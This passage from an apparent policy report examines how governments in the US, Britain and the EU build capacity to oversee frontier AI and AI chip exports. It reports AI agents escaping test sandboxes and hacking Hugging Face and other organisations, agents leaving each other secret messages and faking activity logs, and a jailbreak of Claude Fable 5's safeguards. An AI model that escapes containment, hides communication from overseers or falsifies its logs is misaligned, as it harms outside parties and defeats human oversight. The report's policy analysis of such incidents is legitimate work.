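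The Entity List is a clearer case of a lack of political will. BIS added 465 names in 2023 but, according to Warren, none between 9 October 2025 and the end of July 2026. Warren cites a Reuters report that the bureau held off listing more than 100 companies already flagged as security risks. If so, someone had done the technical work, but the government chose not to use it during its trade truce with China.

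### How many chips reach China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The H100 is an older chip used here as a unit of computing power, so one newer chip counts as more than one H100. The central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

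Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. If outsiders detect a quarter of the trade, for example, the actual number of smuggled chips is four times the number detected. Most of Epoch's uncertainty comes from this detection rate, for which it considered values from 10% to 80%. It then made a separate estimate from the Chinese side by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each was likely to sell. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

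The range is probably too narrow. Averaging the two methods shrinks it, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent, and both methods use some of the same press reports. Two unproven allegations also account for nearly 90% of the known chips. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company.

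The think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch's 169,000 for that year. But Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so the agreement is weak corroboration. Customs records are better corroboration because they do not depend on what journalists found. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference is equivalent to about 180,000 H100s. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, but this difference is large and covers only one route.

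### Penalties and Huang's testimony

Enforcement has become much harsher. Kessler testified that BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that administrative penalties in 2026 were already double the previous year's by July. The settlements he singled out, with Applied Materials ($252 million), Cadence ($95 million) and Bosch ($36 million), were over chipmaking equipment, design software and electronics, not AI chips. Large companies keep records and can pay, whereas a smuggler's shell company may have closed by the time an investigator arrives. For AI chips, Kessler cited an indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme. He also told Congress that enforcement staff had more leads than they could handle.

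On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had obeyed the law. In his written statement, Huang said he did not believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips and conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, to be used if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

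Huang's admission confirms that chips are smuggled but not how many. Senators asked repeatedly how many had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations called the answers evasive in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* McGuire also describes how little a buyer had to show. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, three weeks after BIS banned sales to companies with headquarters in China and four days after its ownership passed to a new Singaporean firm. It had no customers and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. Because it was not Chinese on paper, it then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips without a licence.

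McGuire concludes that the government had outsourced enforcement to private companies. Boeing's case was similar, but Nvidia had even less supervision. Boeing's authorised representatives at least answered to a small FAA office, while nobody at BIS had to approve Nvidia's judgment of a customer in Singapore.

### Inspectors instead of AI experts

An official needs to know very little about AI to check whether a chip is where its owner says it is. According to press reports cited by Epoch, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 processors, but Nvidia's staff could find only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. With 37% missing, an inspector who asked to see ten processors picked at random from the import records would have had a 1% chance (0.63¹⁰) of finding all ten. If only 5% were missing, the inspector would have to ask for 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. A dishonest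 owner could show borrowed or relabelled machines, and a missing chip might be in a warehouse, but an afternoon's visit would have given officials reason to investigate.

Checking exports still requires someone to visit, however. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS checked 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, or about one in 10,000. The total includes every kind of export, which makes the low ratio less damning. But smuggled AI chips mostly go through third countries, so checks on declared exports to China would miss most of them.

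The audit found worse problems with management. Of 642 checks that BIS had ordered over five years, 99 were still open, and officers had never carried out 23 of them. Staff had failed to put the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory cases on a watch list. Managers did not know about the backlog until the auditors told them, partly because the bureau's software cannot flag an overdue check, a problem that forty more officers abroad would not fix.

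Location checks could replace much of the inspectors' work. In one design, a server at a location known to the government sends a chip a coded query and times the response. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that responds within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in China. BIS could then query every chip each week and send officers only where one failed to respond. Officials would still need engineers who could tell whether someone had tampered with the system, and if Nvidia ran it, the government would again be relying on the company it oversees. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia has deployed its own anti-smuggling technology, Fleet Intelligence.

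Location checks cannot show who is using a chip over the internet. Until this autumn, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. On 16 November the administration banned such rentals above a certain scale and began requiring licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. McGuire calls the new rules a positive step, and they close the gap that Megaspeed used. They also send more applications to a licensing unit that has lost a fifth of its staff, and the 2027 budget request would give that unit only 38 of the new posts.

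### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company by letter to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

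On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this, and added that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Commerce then lifted the controls on Anthropic's models, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that OpenAI had the government's permission for a full launch.

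The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Export law fits a model's weights well, but customers never receive the weights. They only send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back. Some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. It is much less clear that using a model from abroad is an export, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access to controlled technology under the law. So the department's authority was probably weaker than Anthropic's quick compliance suggests.

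### What evidence the decision rested on

Both sides agree that a tester got past Fable 5's safeguards, which is called a jailbreak. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He claimed the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

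The partner was reportedly Amazon. As a major investor in Anthropic, Amazon had a reason not to exaggerate, which makes it more likely that the jailbreak was real but doesn't show how dangerous it was. To find that out, someone would have to try the same requests on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 and compare the results with what a skilled attacker could do unaided. If government testers did this before 12 June, they have not published the results.

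The government's motive is also open to doubt. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court after labelling the company a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is hard to explain if the abilities were the only concern, though a specific flaw in one model's safeguards would be a reason to single it out. The models returned after 19 days, but Anthropic may have repaired a serious flaw or officials may have decided it was minor. Outsiders cannot tell which from the public record, but experts with security clearances could if the government let them rerun the test.

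### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed an order that was supposed to provide a regular process. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber tasks. A model that exceeds a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners that the government helps choose. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Judging by how quickly METR evaluates models, 30 days is enough if officials have testers ready.

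The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, decides which models are covered. This makes some sense because the NSA has far more expertise in hacking than CAISSI could afford, and publishing the test would help developers train for it and attackers learn from it. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert able to catch an error. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. Their staff already work on classified projects and take no money from developers, so this would preserve secrecy and add only a modest delay.

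The order covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

### Voluntary access or licensing?

Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article on the legal site Lawfare. Conner had argued this at more length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). No single step amounts to licensing, but after the government had shut down Anthropic's models, a request to OpenAI carried an implied threat. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August and has kept it secret, so the public does not know which models it covers or who qualifies as a trusted partner. The Center for American Progress is liberal, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for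 American Innovation, also described the order as licensing in practice.

The order expressly rules out any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the administration has stressed that the framework is voluntary. Just Security argues that the reason for this wording is legal, because courts would have blocked a compulsory scheme that Congress had not authorised.

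Whether the framework is voluntary depends on what happens to a developer that refuses. Anthropic is the only example, but it refused a request to fix or withdraw a model already on sale, not a request for an early review. No developer is known to have declined a review and launched anyway. Still, Conner's description fits GPT-5.6 well, because OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request and waited 12 days for permission. An applicant for a chip licence is in some ways better off, because it has written rules and a legal deadline of 90 days, even if BIS often misses that deadline.

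### Does weak technical capacity make governments blunter?

A government that understands a technology poorly may act more crudely rather than less often. Suppose officials hear of a flaw in an AI model that has a 10% chance of being serious. If it is serious, it will cause $50 billion of damage unless the model is shut down, so the expected damage is $5 billion. If a shutdown costs $2 billion, officials who cannot test the flaw should order one every time, though nine times out of ten it will be unnecessary. If a shutdown costs $6 billion, they should never order one, and will miss the serious case. Officials with a reliable test would shut down only the dangerous model. On these invented figures, lack of skill leads to unnecessary shutdowns when a shutdown costs less than the expected damage, and to too few shutdowns when it costs more.

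The June order was blunt. It restricted access by nationality to address a flaw in a model's safeguards, cut off Americans as well as foreigners, and risked keeping some of Anthropic's researchers from working on a fix. The November chip rule is broad for a similar reason. BIS could not identify the shell companies, so it now requires licences for five whole countries.

But the June case is weak evidence that a lack of technical skill was the cause. According to Sacks, officials first asked for a narrower remedy. The tool available to them under export law was crude, and the feud with Anthropic may have made them more willing to use it. Two weeks later, with no obvious gain in expertise, the same government obtained a much narrower restriction on GPT-5.6. OpenAI had shown officials the model before launch and was willing to negotiate, so early access and cooperation may matter as much as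 skill.

The September safety pact, which Trump sought after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, depends on the same cooperation. Without monitoring, officials may not learn of a broken promise until something has gone wrong, when their quickest response is a shutdown.

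## Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office

Britain and the European Union have both tried to build the technical capacity to oversee frontier AI from nothing. Britain started by hiring people who could test models, but passed no law requiring developers to cooperate with them. The EU passed its law first and is still hiring the people to apply it.

### Budget, staff and pay in Britain

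Britain opened its AI Safety Institute, a research organisation inside the government, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. By its own account, it has £66 million (about $89 million) a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its budget is eight or nine times CAISI's and slightly more than IFP's estimate for a fully equipped American centre.

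High pay does not explain the difference. Apart from senior executives, employees earn at most £145,000, or about $195,000, according to the Italian outlet Startmag. That is almost exactly the top of the normal federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. Many staff gave up multimillion-dollar salaries at AI companies to take these jobs. Paying the maximum to a hundred technical staff would cost £14.5 million, or 22% of the institute's budget, so it could probably afford higher pay if civil service norms allowed.

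Hiring rules probably matter more than pay. The AI Security Institute can recruit people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, but its other staff must meet the usual civil service nationality requirements. Security vetting narrows the choice for some posts, because the basic checks usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain and the highest clearance at least ten. A researcher who has just arrived from San Francisco can therefore do unclassified work immediately but may wait years to do classified work.

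Several of the institute's leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI and now also advises the prime minister on AI. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, who direct its research, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency.

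### Why developers let the institute in

The institute tests models before and after release. Some tests measure a model's abilities, such as how much it helps with a cyberattack or whether it could copy itself to another computer. Others measure its safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times feature, describes four experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused their direct requests, so they turned to a custom algorithm. A test like this shows how much effort a determined person would need to get past the safeguards, and the developer can try to increase that effort.

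*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes use, including the American one.

This arrangement gives developers free expert testing and lets them fix flaws before the public finds them. The institute's ties to the intelligence services also give it expertise in weapons and hacking that a company cannot easily hire. The institute cannot fine anyone. According to Startmag, it shares many of its findings only with selected companies and parts of government. This confidentiality makes developers more willing to give it access, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the institute was too lenient.

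Startmag reports that developers do not tell the AI Security Institute's researchers how they train their most advanced models. A developer can also refuse to hand over a model, or hand it over and ignore the results. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

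In September 2026, the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. That is longer than the one to two weeks METR gives as the minimum for a whole evaluation, so a developer could have launched a model during that time without any British test. The institute lost part of its technical capacity because officials in another country controlled its access to the models, even though it had lost no staff or money and had not quarrelled with the developers.

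In October the British government tabled a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The Commons committee lists ten gaps in British oversight, including no statutory access to models, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a deployment.

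Compulsion could lose the institute some goodwill. Engineers at a developer may talk freely to visiting researchers but say as little as possible to inspectors who could get their employer into trouble. Britain would also struggle to enforce an inspection order in California unless it was prepared to restrict the company's sales in Britain. But the September episode weakens the case for relying on goodwill alone, because goodwill failed for reasons unrelated to how the institute treated developers. Even if officials seldom used it, a legal right to access would at least give a willing developer grounds to refuse a request from Washington.

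### A test that affected a real software project

In July 2026, a test that the institute ran with live internet access affected a real software project outside the experiment. The same summer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Some of the best-funded testers in the world therefore failed to contain their tests within months of each other. This suggests that testing AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, takes more capacity than testing chatbots, and the British incident is weak evidence that the institute was unusually careless.

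Testing an agent is riskier than testing a chatbot, because an agent can send messages, run code and open accounts, while a chatbot only produces text that testers can throw away. Cutting the agent off from the internet reduces the risk but makes the test less informative, because the agent may behave differently in plainly artificial surroundings. As a compromise, testers can build a sealed imitation of the websites and services the agent would use. This takes computing time and engineers, who must keep updating the imitation as agents get better at recognising one.

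If testers use the live internet, someone has to watch each run, be able to stop it, and know whom to call when an outsider is affected. A simple count of evaluation specialists leaves out this work, so IFP's estimate of what an American centre would cost may be too low for one that tests agents. An agency that has the models but lacks these people would have to either settle for tests that reveal little or risk hurting somebody.

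The institute's own testing also needs oversight. Britain has no law on how developers must contain their models during tests, one of the gaps the Commons committee identified, so it has no such standard for the institute either.

### Pockets of effectiveness

Researchers have studied units like the British institute in much weaker states. The sociologist Erin Metz McDonnell gives one of the fullest accounts in *Patchwork Leviathan* (2020), which draws on fieldwork in Ghana and historical cases from China, Kenya, Brazil and Nigeria. McDonnell wanted to know why a few offices in Ghana's central bank, finance ministry and courts did careful, impartial work while much of the government did not.

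McDonnell argues that almost every government has some capable and committed officials, but they are usually too scattered to change how an office works. A diligent clerk surrounded by indifferent colleagues tends to give up or leave. If a small office gathers enough diligent people, they set the standard, train newcomers to it and notice when someone falls short. These clusters rarely arise by chance, so someone needs the freedom to choose the staff. If one official in twenty is exceptional and a government assigns staff at random, the chance that most of a ten-person office will be exceptional is about three in a million.

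The founders of these offices often know how things are done both abroad and at home. In Ghana, many had learned other ways of running an office while studying or working overseas, and they also understood local politics well enough to get things done. Once the office exists, its managers have to protect it from a government that may pay late, deliver the wrong equipment or expect them to hire a minister's nephew. Other scholars, including Michael Roll and Sam Hickey, put more weight on powerful patrons. A president who needs a working central bank will shield it from interference, at least while the need lasts.

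Pockets of effectiveness decay when their patron leaves or loses interest, when politicians start handing out the jobs as favors, or when the founders leave before training successors. Success can also endanger them, because ministers like to give new tasks to the one office that can carry them out.

The institute fits McDonnell's account of how pockets form. It is small, it chooses its own technical staff under looser rules than other offices, and its leaders combine experience of AI companies and government. It also has political protection. A recruitment notice, the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, advertises direct lines to the prime minister's office, and the opposing party kept the institute after its founder, Rishi Sunak, lost office in July 2024.

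The American centre began in the same month with the same purpose but, without such protection, has stayed small and kept losing directors. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison shows little about what caused the difference. But it is evidence against the idea that the technology alone makes a good testing centre impossible, or that a good start is enough to sustain one.

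Britain's institute already shows some signs of possible decay. It has an interim director, and its staff could earn far more by returning to industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the technical staff, but also suggest that the institute help build a domestic testing industry, set requirements for government purchases and lead research on verification. Each task is reasonable, but together they resemble the added duties that wear down successful units over time.

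But the institute is an imperfect test of the theory, because Britain scores well above the world average for government effectiveness, and running one good office there is much less remarkable than in Ghana. Many of the pockets in McDonnell's book also had legal authority. Nigeria's food and drug agency could seize counterfeit medicines, while the institute can only tell a developer what it found. It is therefore effective at the first two steps of oversight, finding out and judging, but depends on others for the rest.

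### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the legal powers that Britain lacks. Its AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, including every frontier developer that sells in Europe. These providers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out the Commission's powers in the order it would normally use them.

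Officials can first demand documents, such as a developer's technical descriptions and test results. If these are not enough, or if the Commission's panel of independent scientists issues an alert, officials can evaluate the model themselves or appoint experts to do it. The developer must then give them technical access, including to source code on request. The Commission can order the developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also accept promises from the developer and make them binding, which avoids a long dispute but requires someone able to check that the developer has kept them.

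The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. Article 101 of the Act sets the same limit for withholding information or access, so a developer can't lower its maximum fine by refusing to provide them. Christoph mistakenly gives a limit of 1% for these refusals, which would make it cheaper to hide a serious breach than to admit one.

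Almost immediately afterwards, on 10 August, a regulation came into force with detailed rules on how developers must provide access, how the Commission chooses outside experts and how a company can defend itself, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, by about 16 months to 2 December 2027, and its rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that these delays do not affect the powers over general-purpose models. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this matters little for frontier AI because developers have since replaced those models with far more capable ones.

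The law that postponed these rules also gave the AI Office more work. Christoph explains that the office is now the sole supervisor of systems that a developer builds on its own model, and of AI inside very large online platforms. The delay therefore helps national regulators more than it helps the people overseeing frontier developers.

### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office has grown, though more slowly than its duties.

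| Date | Staff employed or planned |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Plan for more than 140 |
| 2025 | More than 125, with 35 more planned by the end of the year |
| June 2026 | More than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit |
| August 2026 | 71 in the two units that enforce the Act |
| 2027 | About 40 more contract posts in those units |

The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* describes the original plan, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives the 2025 figures. Adding 35 people to 125 would have brought the total to at least 160 by the end of 2025, so the office seems to have missed its target. Some senior posts took a long time to fill. Applications for chief scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and Transformer found the post still vacant in 2025. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford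 professor, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told a member of the European Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). That implies between 21 and a little over 40 technical staff, compared with more than 100 at the British institute. Other units employ some technologists too, so the gap may be smaller. The enforcement units are also very small by the standards of aviation oversight. The FAA had 42 people overseeing Boeing alone, while the Commission has 71 people to oversee all providers of general-purpose models and carry out its other duties under the Act.

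In July, the Commission announced 38 additional staff who would begin monitoring AI companies, according to McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026). These appear to be largely the same posts as the 40 or so that the Commission expects to fill during 2027. In *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the European Commission makes those posts subject to the next budget and reserves the right to cancel them. Filling them all would bring the two units to about 111 people. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

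The EU's hiring terms are much more restrictive than Britain's. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a standard test for EU contract staff. The first contract lasts a year, and no one can stay longer than six years. These rules exclude most of the Americans and Britons who have worked on frontier models, and will force those who do join to leave just as they become experienced. The Commission also wants a wide range of specialists, in fields from computer chips and model security to forecasting how AI companies will behave.

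The AI Office can partly make up for the shortage with outside experts. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office, and officials can appoint members to evaluate a model. Most panel members work in academia, according to the European Commission's page on the panel, so they bring knowledge the office lacks but have other jobs. They are best suited to occasional, difficult cases, and the permanent staff would still have to do routine checks on each new model.

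### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

The containment failures of summer 2026 are the first test of the new powers. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

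Bloomberg's sources said in early December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirms only that it is assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It has also asked whether the breaches affected organisations in the EU, and the answer could determine whether it has any authority.

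The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," the lawyer Barry Scannell told Euronews, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Scannell thinks legislators did not foresee agents escaping during tests. A Commission official agreed that the AI Office would not police the testing itself, but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. The Hugging Face breach affected customers in the EU.

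The comparison explains why someone should have authority over an escape, but not whether the Commission does. A model that escapes has not obviously entered the market, since nobody offered it to customers. The Act's exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and neither company intended its model to attack outsiders.

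The Commission has better arguments than the virus comparison. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that developers cannot assume the Act exempts models used only in-house. This matters because OpenAI found that an internal research model had played the broadest role in the Hugging Face breach. The Act's preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes only if they are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. If OpenAI used the model to develop what it sells, the exclusion might not apply.

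Regulators could also examine the developer instead of the test. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose, and Bloomberg's sources believe the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A company that already sells models in Europe might then have to show that its general procedures were sound. This argument seems the most promising because it does not require an escaped model to count as a product, but a court would still have to accept that the duty covers internal research.

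If the narrow reading is adopted, the Commission will have strong powers over models on sale but weak ones over the models that caused that summer's harm, and more staff would not change that. A decision may also take years. The Commission took two years to issue a fine in its first case under its online platform law, which it opened against X in December 2023. Requests for information are faster, and the office sent them within two and a half months of gaining its powers.

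### Building capacity under strain

The British institute shows that a government can build a serious testing centre in about three years. Its cost of £66 million is roughly one pound in every 20,000 that the British state spends, so a shortage of money need not stop other governments. The institute needed looser hiring rules and the prime minister's continued support, which can be easier to arrange for one small office than for a whole civil service.

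The AI Office shows how slowly staffing can grow under the ordinary rules. It took about two years to reach the size planned in 2024, and by then its job had grown. But the Commission can compel developers to answer its questions, which Britain cannot, and it found their voluntary disclosures after the summer's incidents insufficient. Britain's institute sees models before release, a stage at which the Commission's authority is disputed.

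Cooperation could therefore help both. The Commission could use the institute's findings to decide which models to investigate, and it could demand documents that developers keep from British researchers. But developers might share less with the institute if they expected its findings to reach a body that could fine them.

Neither case fully shows whether a government can build this capacity while the rest of it is shrinking, because the British state was not weak by international standards and the Commission was adding staff to its AI work throughout. A government that had lost an eighth of its workforce would have fewer experienced administrators to run recruitment and connect test results to decisions. It would also compete for the same specialists. One of the AI Office's early recruits came from the British institute, so one capital can build a new pocket of effectiveness partly by taking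 staff from another.

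## State laws in California, New York and Illinois, and private audits

California, New York and Illinois require the largest frontier AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require them to hire outside auditors. No federal law imposes these duties. None of the three states requires its officials to test models, which keeps the laws cheap to administer, but someone still has to judge what the developers submit.

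### What each law leaves to the state

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit the risk of a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The law does not specify what a good framework contains. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in an analysis that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage such risks.

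Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers send the office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report dangers, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed this protection, which now mainly covers staff whose job is to manage those risks.

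SB 53 leaves so much to developers partly because they know more than the state does. Its approach, called "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Ziosi explains in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so they design the safety practices and the government checks their claims. But a government without the expertise to write detailed rules may not have enough to check those claims either.

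| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |

The information about the Illinois recipients comes from Particle News, which described the bill before the governor signed it. Fines for a first violation go up to $1 million in all three states. New York also requires large developers to register.

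California budgeted for very little expertise. The governor's proposal, described in the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), would give the Office of Emergency Services two posts and $618,000 a year to receive incident reports and risk summaries. The same budget would give the office three posts to help cities and counties plan pet evacuations. The state's Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, would get eight posts and $2.2 million. An earlier estimate, in the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), listed the department's new staff as attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and secretaries. A separate bill to build a team of AI experts in the department stalled in committee in August 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 69* page.

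At least one person at the emergency office can probably judge a safety framework, because Michael Chen joined the office after helping to write *Trust but Verify*. Two other contributors to the report went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The office also runs the state's cybersecurity centre, whose staff should be better at assessing a hacking incident than at assessing a model that deceives its makers.

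New York gave its law to a more suitable agency, the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and enforces cybersecurity rules and so has experience questioning reluctant firms. Its new AI office can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it could demand fuller reports without waiting for the legislature. Under the governor's original plan, the office would also publish yearly findings on developers' compliance, Mondaq reports. But bank examiners can't test AI models, so the office will have to recruit people who can.

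### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has led developers to publish frameworks, but it has produced almost no public information about incidents. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will not release its first anonymised summaries until 2027, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reported.

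In the summer's best-known AI incident, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. A deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's law. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law requires reports of death, injury or catastrophic harm and excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running.

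The legal position seems less clear than that. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to measure how well its models could hack, not to elicit deception, but the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to METR's investigation. Whether OpenAI had to report this may therefore depend on how much the episode revealed about catastrophic risk, which is a technical question. The state has not published its reasoning.

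California learned of the hack without a required report, but only because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose it. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and would rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. OpenAI, which opposed a stricter California bill in 2024, now wants SB 53 strengthened.

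Defenders of the narrow law have a reasonable case too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A published framework also gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, and it costs the state almost nothing. That argument is much weaker for incident reports, which only officials see.

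### An invented incident report

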